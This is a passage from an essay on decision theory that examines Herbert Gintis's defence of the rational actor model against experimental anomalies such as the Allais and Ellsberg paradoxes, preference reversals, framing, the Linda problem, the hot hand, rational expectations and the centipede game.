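In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller, imaginary prizes. When one option was a certain prize, 82% took it. When both options were risky, 83% took the one with the larger prize, and 61% made both choices. The effect is famous but does not always appear. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in 2022 and found it mainly where the prizes were large and imaginary. Under some other conditions the pattern tended to reverse.

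Someone who chooses A and D can still have one stable, non-circular ranking of the lotteries, such as A, B, D, C. She breaks only the axiom that expected utility theory adds to the requirements for such a ranking.

Gintis doesn't regard her choices as a mistake, and he points out that regret theory can represent them as consistent. In regret theory, the value of a prize depends on what the rejected lottery would have paid, so winning nothing from B hurts more because A would have paid a million. But this explains the choices only if each lottery has its own draw. When one ticket determines what both lotteries would have paid, as in the table, ticket 1 brings the same regret after D as after B. Regret theory also permits circular choices, so it preserves only a weak form of consistency.

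### Ellsberg's urns

Savage's theory allows almost any opinion about unknown odds, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that don't fit any of them. In Gintis's version, urn A holds 51 red balls and 49 white ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and white balls, but the player doesn't know how many are red. She picks an urn, draws a ball from it, and wins $10 if the ball is red. Then she plays again, but this time she wins if the ball is white. Many people pick urn A both times.

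Let p be her probability of drawing red from urn B. If she picks A when red wins, p can't be more than 0.51. If she picks A when white wins, 1 − p can't be more than 0.49, so p can't be less than 0.51. Only a p of exactly 0.51 fits both choices, and then she would have no reason to favour either urn. If she firmly prefers A both times, no single value of p fits her preferences.

Ellsberg's urn A held 50 balls of each colour, so a person who thought red and white equally likely in urn B could have picked A twice just to break a tie. Gintis's uneven numbers remove that tie. When betting on white, the same person would win half the time by picking B but only 49% of the time by picking A, so picking A costs her ten cents on average.

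Like Allais's choices, these are not circular. A woman can rank all the bets in a single list, with "red from A" above "red from B" and "white from A" above "white from B". But her choices conflict with Savage's P2, which requires her to ignore the cases where both bets would pay the same. That leaves only the cases where one ball is red and the other white. Picking A for red shows that she would rather have the prize when A's ball is the red one, but picking A for white shows the opposite.

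Gintis calls this a performance error. Urn B looks riskier because its contents are unknown, and he thinks people need a modern argument about probability to see that it isn't. In one such argument, a coin toss decides which colour wins, so a draw from either urn has exactly a one in two chance of winning, whatever urn B contains. He says most intelligent people who see the analysis change their choices without changing what they want.

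This is a sensible test for error, but people don't always pass it. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had broken it went on doing so. Other evidence fits Gintis's view better. Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people who avoided an urn with unknown contents also tended to avoid one whose contents depended on a lottery with known odds. Those people were probably struggling with the calculation, since the second urn involved no unknown odds. Later experiments found a weaker link. Some theorists defend Ellsberg's choices as reasonable and so see no error to correct.

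### Prices that contradict choices

A person who prefers one of two lottery tickets but puts a higher price on the other has a more basic problem, because no single ranking fits both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce this conflict. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

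In the first experiment, which used imaginary money, 173 students chose between such bets and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. 127 of them priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Across all the students, the bet they had turned down got the higher price after about 83% of choices of the safe bet and about 6% of choices of the long shot.

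Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by how people set prices. People start with the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough, so they overprice the long shot. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and focus more on the odds.

The reversals persisted when people had more reason to be careful. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. In about 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot. One student chose the safe bet three times and asked 400 points for it each time, but asked 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot. In the interview transcript, he answers "Yeah" when Lichtenstein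 asks whether he is satisfied with his bids and choices.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They paid participants real money and tried to rule out a series of other explanations, but the reversals persisted.

Gintis dismisses the reversals as near-ties. He says experimenters have found them only when the two bets are so close in expected value that it takes a calculator or fast mental arithmetic to tell which is better, and that people then naturally rely on poor cues. By his calculation, the average gap was 2.51% for Grether and Plott's bets and 13.01% for those in a 1990 article by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman. On a $4 bet, these gaps are about 10 cents and 52 cents. Ten cents may well be too little to notice,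 but 52 cents is large for a near-tie.

Expected value is also a poor measure of how close a choice feels. A cautious person may strongly prefer a 99% chance of $4 to a 33% chance of $16, even though the expected values are nearly equal. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Those who chose the safe bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't. On average, they asked $3.56 more than the expected value for the long shots and 7 cents less for the safe bets, whereas people who were almost indifferent should have named similar prices. People guessing between near-equals would also have reversed about equally often in each direction.

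In their 1990 article, Tversky and his colleagues traced about two thirds of the reversals to prices that were too high for the long shot, and only about a tenth to circular preferences. Most people who reverse may therefore choose by a fairly stable ranking and set prices by a different one. Gintis's better point is that in daily life people seldom weigh up lotteries alone, but imitate others who have done well. Imitation might limit the harm from reversals, much as losing money stopped people from reversing in the experiments that Arkes and colleagues reviewed.

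### Saving 200 or losing 400

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group chose between the same options, described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, only 22% chose the certain programme. If the two groups had the same mix of opinions, at least half of the students would have changed their choice when the wording changed.

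A collaboration called Many Labs repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and reported in 2014 that the effect was real, though about half as large as in the original.

Savage's postulates don't mention wording, because they are about acts, not descriptions of acts. An act has one place in the ranking, however it is described. Someone whose choice between the two programmes changes with the wording therefore has no single ranking of them.

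Gintis gives three replies to findings of this kind. The most convincing concerns laboratory games, where people often behave differently if the experimenter calls the other player a "partner" rather than an "opponent". The word "partner" gives them a reason to expect cooperation, and many people like to cooperate with those who do the same. Their beliefs have changed, so their choices need not conflict. But this reply doesn't apply to the disease problem, where the students had no partner. When people respond differently to gains and losses, Gintis says in one place that they are making performance errors, and in another that their choices become consistent once the theorist counts the starting point as part of the option. These two replies seem hard to combine, because if people have made a mistake, a ranking that fits the mistake doesn't represent what they want.

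The wording might also convey information about the disease. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and he found no framing effect when he added the word "exactly". Other experimenters have removed the ambiguity and still found the effect, so the ambiguity probably explains only part of it.

### Wason's cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people can tell what would break a rule. In Gintis's version, each card has A or B on one side and 1 or 2 on the other. People see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, and the rule is that every vowel must have an odd number on its back. They must name the cards they have to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 2, because only a card with an A and a 2 can break it. About 15% of college students get this right. Many pick A and 1, although the card showing 1 obeys the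 rule whatever is on its back.

This experiment doesn't reveal any conflict between choices. A student who turned over A and 1 every time she met the puzzle would be consistent, and if she believed this was the best way to check the rule, she would be acting sensibly on her belief. Her mistake is failing to work out an implication, which violates coherence only in the strict form that requires certainty about every truth of logic.

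Gintis attributes people's answers to the word "if". Logicians count "if France is in Africa, then Paris is in Europe" as true because Paris is in Europe, whereas in ordinary speech "if" suggests that one thing leads to the other. That is a fair complaint about many logic puzzles, but it doesn't explain the answers to this one, because a card with an A and a 2 would break the rule on either reading. Some people may think the rule works both ways, so that an odd number also requires a vowel, but then they should turn over all four cards.

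Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offered a more interesting defence in 1994. A doctor who wants to find out whether a rare food makes people ill learns more by asking sick people what they have eaten than by asking the far larger number of healthy people. Turning over the 1 is like asking the sick people. This is a good way to investigate the world, but not a good way to test a rule about only four cards.

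People do much better when the rule is familiar, for example that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that about three quarters of students solved a version like this. Gintis concludes that most people have no trouble with logic in daily life. He may be right, but good reasoners can also solve unfamiliar problems, and the students who solved the drinking version did badly when the rule was about letters and numbers.

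### The witness and the taxi

Kahneman and Tversky devised a problem about a taxi that hits someone at night and drives off. In this city 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was blue is

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29,

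or about 41%. The most common answer is 80%, as though the numbers of green and blue taxis made no difference. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

The answer of 80% is incoherent if the person accepts 15% as her own probability before she hears the witness, and a bookmaker could then exploit her with called-off bets. But 80% is right if she starts out thinking that the two colours are equally likely to be involved. She would then have to believe that each blue taxi is nearly six times as likely to hit someone as each green one, which is strange but coherent. The problem therefore tests whether people use the evidence they have, and it tests coherence only if they accept the experimenter's figures.

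Most people don't seem to assume that blue taxis are driven more recklessly. When Tversky and Kahneman told people that the two companies were the same size but that green taxis caused 85% of the accidents, the typical answer fell to about 60%. People apparently pay more attention to a base rate when it looks like a cause. They also do better when the problem is stated in counts. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue taxis and 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so 12 of the 29 taxis she called blue would be blue. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that presenting problems this way raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%.

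Gintis considers base-rate neglect another performance error, and observes that the laws of probability were discovered recently and take years to learn. People do better when the problem is stated in counts, which supports him, because those who can solve it in one form presumably want the right answer in the other. However, describing people as maximising expected utility still requires them to have coherent beliefs, and someone who gives 15%, trusts the tests and concludes 80% has incoherent ones.

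### Linda

The Linda problem tests whether people's probability judgments are consistent, not whether they are right about Linda. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described her as a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

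Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so no facts about Linda could make her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose a student gives the first a probability of 30% and the second 10%. A bookmaker sells him a bet that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, for 30 cents, and buys from him a bet that pays $1 if she is a bank teller, for 10 cents. If she is a feminist bank teller, he collects $1 and pays out $1, so he loses 20 cents. He also loses 20 cents if she isn't a bank teller, because neither bet pays. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, he loses $1.20. His beliefs are incoherent, provided that he means probability and would bet accordingly.

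Gintis doubts that people mean this. He says he knows many people who give the "incorrect" answer and has never seen them make simple logical errors in daily life. In ordinary conversation, a listener assumes that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so the students may have thought the experimenter wanted them to take Linda's politics into account. "More likely" can also have other meanings. Gintis imagines looking for Linda's folder in one of two piles, one for all bank tellers and one for feminist bank tellers. He would search the feminist pile first. Suppose that pile held 50 folders and the other 1,000, and that Linda was a bank teller and 80% likely to be a feminist. He would then have an 80% chance of finding her folder after searching only 50, even though he knows that the larger pile is more likely to contain it.

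Bets test this explanation well, because a person who wants to win money has no reason to consider what the experimenter was hinting at. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still picked the longer one. When they reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% did so. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that 58% of people made the error without payment and 33% did when they could earn money for the correct answer. Among groups of three who discussed the question for money, only about 10% did.

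Conversational hints are less likely to explain the results of another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 if the sequence they picked appeared in 20 rolls. Two of the choices were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter, so anyone who wins with GRGRRR would also have won with RGRRR. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money picked the longer sequence, probably because its extra green made it look more typical of the die. In 2002, Ashley Sides and colleagues also found many such errors when people bet on future events.

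The conversational explanation therefore accounts for some of the original 85%, and payment and discussion reduce the figure further. But many people still prefer a bet that pays only if another bet with the same prize also pays, which clearly violates the axioms.

### The hot hand

A belief in streaks is more like Martin's faith in the moon. Someone who expects tails after a run of heads can be coherent, as Desmond was, so the only objection to his belief is that the evidence is against it. Gintis lists several beliefs of this kind, including traders' theories about share prices. His main example is the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. He says he has yet to meet a fan who doesn't believe in it, though by his account Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky showed in 1985 that it does not exist. When he presented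 their evidence to graduating students at Columbia University who had studied probability with him, many wrote that they didn't believe the evidence.

The students had some reason to believe in the hot hand. In the key experiment, 26 college players took up to 100 shots each from a distance at which they were expected to score about half the time. On average, they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this comparison was biased against finding a hot hand.

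Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. Suppose someone writes down the result of every toss that comes straight after a head, then works out what share of them were heads.

| Tosses | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

All eight series are equally likely, and six of them give a share. Those six shares add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%. Yet the coin is fair, and four of the eight results in the middle column are heads. The average comes out too low because each series counts equally, however many results it contains. HHH supplies two heads but counts no more than HTT, which supplies a single tail.

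Gilovich and his colleagues calculated percentages for each player and then averaged them, so each player's shots were like one series of tosses. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that a player with a constant 50% chance of scoring would, over 100 shots, appear to do about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Correcting for this raised the average advantage after a streak of hits from three points to 13 among the 25 players who had streaks of both kinds. Thirteen points is about the difference between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA. Nineteen of the 25 players did better after hits.

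The correction had the same effect on other data. In a replication with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, it changed a difference of −2 percentage points to +18. In 28 years of an American three-point contest, the 33 players who had taken at least 100 shots did eight percentage points better after streaks, on average.

Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players and coaches may still see a hot hand where there is none, or overestimate a real one. But people who bet on the shots in the original experiment could predict them to some extent. The players' hit rate was about seven percentage points higher when the bettors had predicted a hit than when they had predicted a miss.

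For thirty years, then, psychologists and economists cited a mostly correct belief as a model case of irrationality. An observer needs to have the evidence right to call a belief unreasonable, but he can see that two of a person's answers conflict without knowing anything about basketball or Linda.

### When is an error only a performance error?

Stanovich and West, in *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, list four ways to defend human rationality against the experiments. A defender can say that people made performance errors, that the problems require too much computation, that the experimenters apply the wrong standard, or that people understand the task differently. Linguists call it a performance error when a tired speaker who knows the grammar garbles a sentence. If such slips explained all the wrong answers, doing well on one problem would barely predict doing well on the next. Stanovich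 and West found that people who did well on one reasoning task tended to do well on others, and concluded that slips explain little.

Gintis uses the term "performance error" more broadly, for incorrect beliefs about how to get the best result. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Robyn LeBoeuf argued in 2002 that explaining the findings as performance errors trivialises them, since such errors should be random and those in the experiments are systematic. Gintis replies that performance errors can be systematic too. People who ignore base rates, for example, make the same mistake repeatedly.

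He is right that errors can be systematic. A child who always forgets to carry the one gets predictably wrong answers but still wants the right total. Random slips tend to cancel out across many people, so an economist predicting a market can often ignore them. Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out, and a model that omits them will be consistently wrong in one direction. Shafir and LeBoeuf therefore have the stronger case when it comes to prediction.

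Whether an error breaks the axioms also depends on what it affects. If it affects only someone's opinion of a basketball player, her choices may still satisfy every axiom. If it makes her put a higher price on the long shot than on the safe bet and then choose the safe bet, her answers conflict, whatever the cause. If she would want to correct them once she noticed the conflict, the axioms may still be good advice for her, even though they don't describe what she did.

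Theorists can sometimes remove a conflict by redescribing the options, for example by counting regret as part of an outcome.

| Finding | Standard broken | Would redescribing the options remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Allais's lotteries | Independence; one stable ranking is still possible | Yes, if regret or disappointment counts as part of the outcome |
| Ellsberg's urns | Coherent beliefs, through P2; one stable ranking is still possible | Yes, if betting on unknown odds counts as part of the outcome |
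| Preference reversals | One stable ranking | Only if pricing a bet and choosing it count as different options |
| Framing | One stable ranking | Only if the wording counts as part of the option |
| Wason's cards | Good problem-solving | There is no conflict between choices to remove |
| Base-rate neglect | Use of evidence; also coherence, if the person accepts the stated figures | No, though a different prior would |
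| Linda | Coherence, if people mean probability and would bet on it | No, though a different meaning of "probable" would |
| Bets on the longer dice sequence | Consistent choice between bets | Only if the look of a sequence is worth something in itself |
| Belief in streaks | Reasonable belief, where the evidence is against it; for the hot hand it mostly isn't | There is no conflict between choices to remove |

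## Do critics confuse the standards, or do economists?

Gintis answers the experiments one at a time, but he also thinks the people who cite them attack a far more demanding theory than the one economists need. In *The Bounds of Reason*, he calls someone a rational actor if their preferences are consistent, and requires nothing else. If rationality implied selfishness, he writes, "the only rational individuals would be sociopaths". In his 2006 paper, he adds that people need not consciously maximise anything, that their choices may be bad for them, and that they may hold false beliefs or even respond wrongly to new evidence. So proving that people are kind, ignorant or bad at arithmetic does not refute the model. Gintis later called every argument he had seen for rejecting the model specious.

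Duck of Minerva's *Rational choice agency and structure* (2013) makes the same complaint in political science, saying that about 99% of the statements its author had seen about rational choice were false. Roughly half said the theory could not include things that existing models already included. The rest said the theory requires assumptions that many models make but need not. The post compares these critics to someone who notices that English-speaking scholars neglect a subject and concludes that nobody can discuss it in English.

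The comparison is good, but it doesn't clear the scholars of blame. If nearly everyone who writes in English ignores a subject, a reader can fairly complain about what they write, though not about the language. Likewise, a critic of economics may be wrong about the axioms but right about most of the models economists build on them.

Gintis blames much of the trouble on the word "rational". In *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory* (2005), he calls it a misnomer because it suggests someone who can give reasons, keeps calm and looks after himself. Biologists use the same model to explain the behaviour of fruit flies and spiders, without supposing that these animals deliberate. By 2006 he had found that other scientists could hardly discuss the model calmly under its usual name, so he renamed it the beliefs, preferences and constraints (BPC) model. The new name also gives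 beliefs more prominence, although consistency constrains them less than it constrains preferences. Gintis admits this, calling beliefs "the underdeveloped member of the BPC trilogy" and saying there is no compelling theory of how a rational person acquires them.

### Simon and the problem solvers

In a 1955 article, Herbert Simon described the "economic man" he wanted to replace. This man has knowledge of his surroundings that is "at least impressively clear and voluminous", a stable system of preferences, and the ability to calculate which available option ranks highest in that system. Only the stable preferences are a matter of consistency, and Simon objected mainly to the knowledge and the calculation.

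Simon's alternative, satisficing, often produces consistent choices. Suppose a woman looks at flats until she finds one that is good enough, and the agent always shows them in alphabetical order of street. If every list includes a flat that is good enough, she chooses as though she ranked acceptable flats above unacceptable ones, and acceptable flats alphabetically. If the agent starts to shuffle the list, she may take a flat in Mill Lane one week and one in Station Road the next, though both were available each time. She might strongly prefer Mill Lane if she saw both on the same afternoon, even though an observer could call her indifferent between them. Satisficing can therefore break the axioms, but Simon's case against economic man doesn't depend on such violations.

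Gintis agrees that information is costly and that nobody can process unlimited amounts of it. He considers Simon's view compatible with the model, but objects to what others have concluded from it. The psychologist David Krantz, for example, wrote in 1991 that people "do and should act as problem solvers, not maximizers". Gintis replies that anyone with consistent preferences can be described as maximising something. He adds that a problem solver who decides how good a solution has to be must balance accuracy against effort, and that the model is designed to handle such trade-offs.

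His reply works against someone who thinks satisficers can't have a utility function, but it is less effective against Krantz, who was talking about how people choose and how they should. Greta, the antiques dealer, had a utility function too, and it neither described how she packed her bag nor gave her a reason to leave $7 behind.

Gerd Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten make a similar objection in a book they edited in 2001. They imagine engineers building a robot to catch a high ball. One team programs it to calculate the ball's path from its speed, angle and spin and from the wind. Another team copies human players, who keep their eyes on the ball and adjust their running speed so that the angle of their gaze stays the same. Gintis answers that billiards players don't solve differential equations either, yet equations describe their shots well. But the two robots would behave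 differently. The first could run to the right spot and wait, while the second would arrive at the same time as the ball. Gigerenzer and Selten want to know how people solve problems, which is one of the wider standards, and a model of consistent choice doesn't explain this.

Gigerenzer has also attacked consistency itself, by asking whether there is any evidence that incoherence harms people. He has argued against each standard separately, so he can hardly have confused the two.

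### Kahneman, Tversky and the axioms

The accusation is least convincing against Kahneman and Tversky. They introduced their 1979 article on risky choices as "a critique of expected utility theory as a descriptive model". In 1981, before presenting the disease problem, they observed that people disagree about the definition of rationality but generally agree that rational choices should meet "some elementary requirements of consistency and coherence". In 1986 they listed the principles behind expected utility theory, including transitivity and the rule that describing the same options differently should not change the choice. They then judged the departures from the theory "too widespread to be ignored, too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

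Kahneman even explained the difference between the standards to a general audience. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that for economists a rational person "can believe in ghosts so long as all her other beliefs are consistent" with their existence. He also disliked hearing that his work with Tversky had proved people irrational, because to most readers the word suggests someone impulsive who won't listen to argument. Many of their early experiments were about how people judge frequencies and use evidence, but they understood the axioms when they discussed them.

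In *The Bounds of Reason*, Gintis accuses researchers who report finding inconsistent preferences of "a conceptual error". He thinks they describe the options in too little detail, leaving out whether the chooser is hungry, frightened or already rich. This differs from accusing them of confusing consistency with wider rationality. He disputes whether the preferences are inconsistent, and so concedes that the experimenters were testing for consistency.

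In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman also complained that earlier models "served double duty as normative logics and as idealized descriptive models" (quoted in Davis 2018, *Extending behavioral economics' methodological critique of rational choice theory*). Blume and Easley criticise textbooks for much the same reason. Davis takes the complaint too far when he argues that a theory built on axioms admits only the information its axioms contain, so that anyone who assumes transitive preferences can dismiss evidence of circular ones as irrelevant. Here he blames the mathematics for the habits of some of its users. A stubborn economist might dismiss such evidence, but the axioms don't justify doing so, because whether anyone has transitive preferences is a question for experiments.

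### Sen's rational fool

"Rational Fools", a 1977 essay by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, begins with the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who held that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Sen was more interested in how economists had come to treat consistency and self-interest as the same thing than in attacking selfish economic man, though many readers remember the essay as such an attack.

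Amartya Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first says, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If choosing something proves that a person is better off with it, the second boy is right. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he wanted it.

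Sen therefore distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing that the police are torturing prisoners makes a woman ill, she helps herself as well as the prisoners by trying to stop it, and Sen calls this sympathy. If she feels no worse but tries to stop it because she thinks torture is wrong, he calls it commitment. She might make the same choices in both cases. An economist can represent both with a preference ranking, but in the second case he can't infer that she is better off when she gets what she ranks higher. Sen writes that a man may be rational in the limited sense of "revealing no inconsistencies in his choice behavior" and still be a bit of a fool, if he sees no difference between what he chooses, what benefits him and what he thinks right.

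Other critics have followed Sen in distinguishing the meanings. Hodgson, an economist who cites him, separates rationality as consistent behaviour from rationality as getting the largest possible reward, usually in money. Gintis does not dispute this distinction. His own examples include an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which advisers could earn more by misleading a stranger. Among the advisers, 83% told the truth when lying would have gained them little and cost the stranger a lot, and 48% did so when lying would have gained them as much as it cost the stranger. This is strong evidence that people are not purely selfish, but it does not show that they are inconsistent, because people who value honesty may still give it up when it would lose them enough money.

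None of these well-known critics made quite the mistake that Gintis describes, though people who repeat their findings often do. *Revisiting the criticisms of rational choice theories* makes the more modest point that critics have not always considered how many variants of the theory there are, which is also true of its defenders.

### Two views among economists

Blume and Easley think the debate is confused partly because economists hold two views of rationality. On the first view, rationality is only consistency of choice. They compare this to radical behaviourism, the doctrine in psychology that two states of mind differ only if some behaviour differs. A leading graduate textbook recommends the approach because it gives the theory of choice "an entirely behavioral foundation".

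On the second view, beliefs and desires are real states of mind that lead people to act. This is a tidier version of the psychology people use to understand each other, and Blume and Easley say that economists rely on it whenever they try to explain anything. Adam Smith described a hunter who makes better bows than his companions and finds that he gets more meat by trading them than by hunting. A list of his exchanges would not explain how his trade began, unless we also assume that he wants meat and notices that trading gets him more of it.

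Economists can move between the two views without noticing. They defend the model by saying that it assumes only consistency, but when they use it, they reason about what investors want and expect. Some try to combine the views by granting that beliefs and desires exist while insisting that only choices can reveal them. But as Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation showed, choices alone don't reveal beliefs, so this compromise leaves economists without evidence for the beliefs in their explanations.

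Gintis changes position too. Blume and Easley say only "the strawman regularly beaten up by rationality's critics" believes the mind runs a procedure for maximising utility. But Gintis cites neuroscientists who found that the brain represents the value of each option by how fast certain nerve cells fire, then selects the option with the highest rate. He concludes that expected utility is more than an "as if" story. He may be right, but this is a claim about how people choose, so critics who say people don't choose that way are attacking something he believes.

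### When the model requires correct beliefs

The most important addition is the hypothesis of rational expectations. In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed that businesses' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He called such expectations rational, but acknowledged that the name risked "confusing this purely descriptive hypothesis with a pronouncement" about what firms ought to do.

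Muth's hypothesis requires more than consistent choice, as an example with potato farmers shows. Suppose a sack sells for $12 minus $1 for every thousand tonnes harvested, and farmers grow a thousand tonnes for every dollar they expect a sack to fetch. If they expect last year's price of $8, they grow 8,000 tonnes and the price falls to $4. Next year they expect $4, grow 4,000 tonnes, and the price returns to $8, a cycle that can continue for ever. Each farmer grows the amount that would earn him the most at the price he expects, so his choices are consistent, but his forecast is wrong every year. On Muth's hypothesis the farmers expect $6, because that is the only forecast that comes true when everyone acts on it.

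Muth's farmers forecast better than consistency requires, and one could reasonably expect real farmers to notice the pattern after a few bad harvests. Blume and Easley consider this usual defence ambiguous. It might mean that people do correct their beliefs, a factual claim that is very difficult to test, or that they should. They report that in complex settings reasonable methods of learning can easily fail to produce correct expectations. They also call the label "rational expectations" "a nice rhetorical move", because anyone who doubts the hypothesis seems to be accusing people of irrationality.

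According to Blume and Easley, most applied work still assumes selfish preferences, expected utility and either rational expectations or its counterpart in game theory, though rationality requires none of these. A psychologist who criticizes the work in an economics journal may be attacking all three assumptions at once. Her description of that work is correct, even if she is wrong to think that rationality requires them.

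### Stopping and continuing

In game theory, the counterpart of rational expectations is Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best they can given what the others do. In effect, everyone's beliefs about the others are correct. Gintis himself uses the centipede game to show that consistency doesn't lead to Nash equilibrium.

In a short version, Cora and Dev start with $2 each and take turns. On each turn, the player can either stop the game and take $2 from the other player, or continue and receive $1 from the experimenter. The game ends after at most four moves.

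| Move | Player | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cora | Cora $4, Dev $0 | Cora $3, Dev $2 |
| 2 | Dev | Cora $1, Dev $4 | Cora $3, Dev $3 |
| 3 | Cora | Cora $5, Dev $1 | Cora $4, Dev $3 |
| 4 | Dev | Cora $2, Dev $5 | Cora $4, Dev $4 |

Game theorists usually solve this by backward induction, which starts from the end. At the last move Dev would stop, because he prefers $5 to $4. Cora foresees this at the third move, so she stops and takes $5 rather than the $2 he would leave her. Dev foresees that at the second move, so he stops and takes $4 rather than $1. Cora therefore stops at the first move, and she gets $4 and Dev gets nothing, though they could have had $4 each.

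Suppose instead that Cora thinks there is a 90% chance that Dev will continue if she does. If she continues now and stops at her next turn, she expects 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $1, or $4.60. This is more than the $4 she would get by stopping, so she continues. Dev takes this as a sign of generosity and now thinks there is an 80% chance that she will continue again. If he continues and then stops at the last move, he expects 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $1, or $4.20, so he continues too. Cora then stops, which leaves him with $1.

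Both players maximised their expected winnings given their beliefs. Dev was wrong about Cora, but no consistency axiom rules out false beliefs. The backward-induction result requires assuming much more than consistency. In 1995 Aumann proved that the first player stops at once if it is common knowledge that both would choose rationally at every turn, including turns the game never reaches. Common knowledge means that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

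Even certainty that the other player maximises isn't enough without the assumption about turns never reached. Dev might expect Cora to stop immediately, in which case he loses nothing by planning to continue, since he doesn't expect a turn. If Cora guesses this, she does best to continue. Game theorists call strategies that survive this kind of reasoning rationalisable, and in 2006 Gintis wrote that rationality can guarantee no more than that. In 2005, though, he had called it an "excessively weak concept of rationality", because it assumes nothing about how people behave at turns they don't expect to reach. That seems the better judgment, since Dev's plan stops making sense as soon as he has to carry it out. It also means that Gintis wants more than consistency when he studies games.

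In 1992 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had people play centipede games with growing sums of money, and only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move. A year later Selten, who went on to edit the 2001 book with Gigerenzer, described any first move other than stopping as a "failure to behave according to one's rational insights". Selten was a prominent game theorist, not a critic of the model, and he used "rational" to mean much more than consistency.

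Another game shows that playing the equilibrium can be a poor choice. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't be more than about 67, so nobody should name a higher number. If nobody does, the winning number can't be more than about 44, and if everyone sees that, it can't be more than about 30. The reasoning ends only at zero, which is the Nash equilibrium. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, Gintis reports, 44% of the players reasoned one step in this way, 37% two steps and fewer than 4% any further. The average number was about 37, so the best answer was about 24, and a player who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost.

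### Must rational people start from the same beliefs?

Theorists can remove many of these possibilities by assuming that all players have a common prior. Gintis notes that if players in the centipede game assign the same probabilities to when each of them would stop, only the equilibrium remains. John Harsanyi defended the assumption of a common prior in 1967 by arguing that rational people can differ in their beliefs only because they have received different information.

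This matters even in a simple trade. Asha thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. If Ben sells her, for 55 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, each expects to gain 15 cents. If they have different priors, that is enough to explain their disagreement, and both are glad to trade. But if they share a prior, each has to wonder what the other has seen that makes them willing to trade. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". Once their probabilities for rain are common knowledge, they must be equal.

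Asha and Ben are both coherent whether or not they share a prior, so Harsanyi's assumption of a common prior doesn't follow from coherence. The assumption is close to Jaynes's view that the same information permits only one set of probabilities, which permissivists reject. Gintis says that Harsanyi's argument needs a notion of rationality that "goes far beyond choice consistency", and that the evidence hasn't supported it. On this point Gintis and his opponents agree that economists have been asking for too much.

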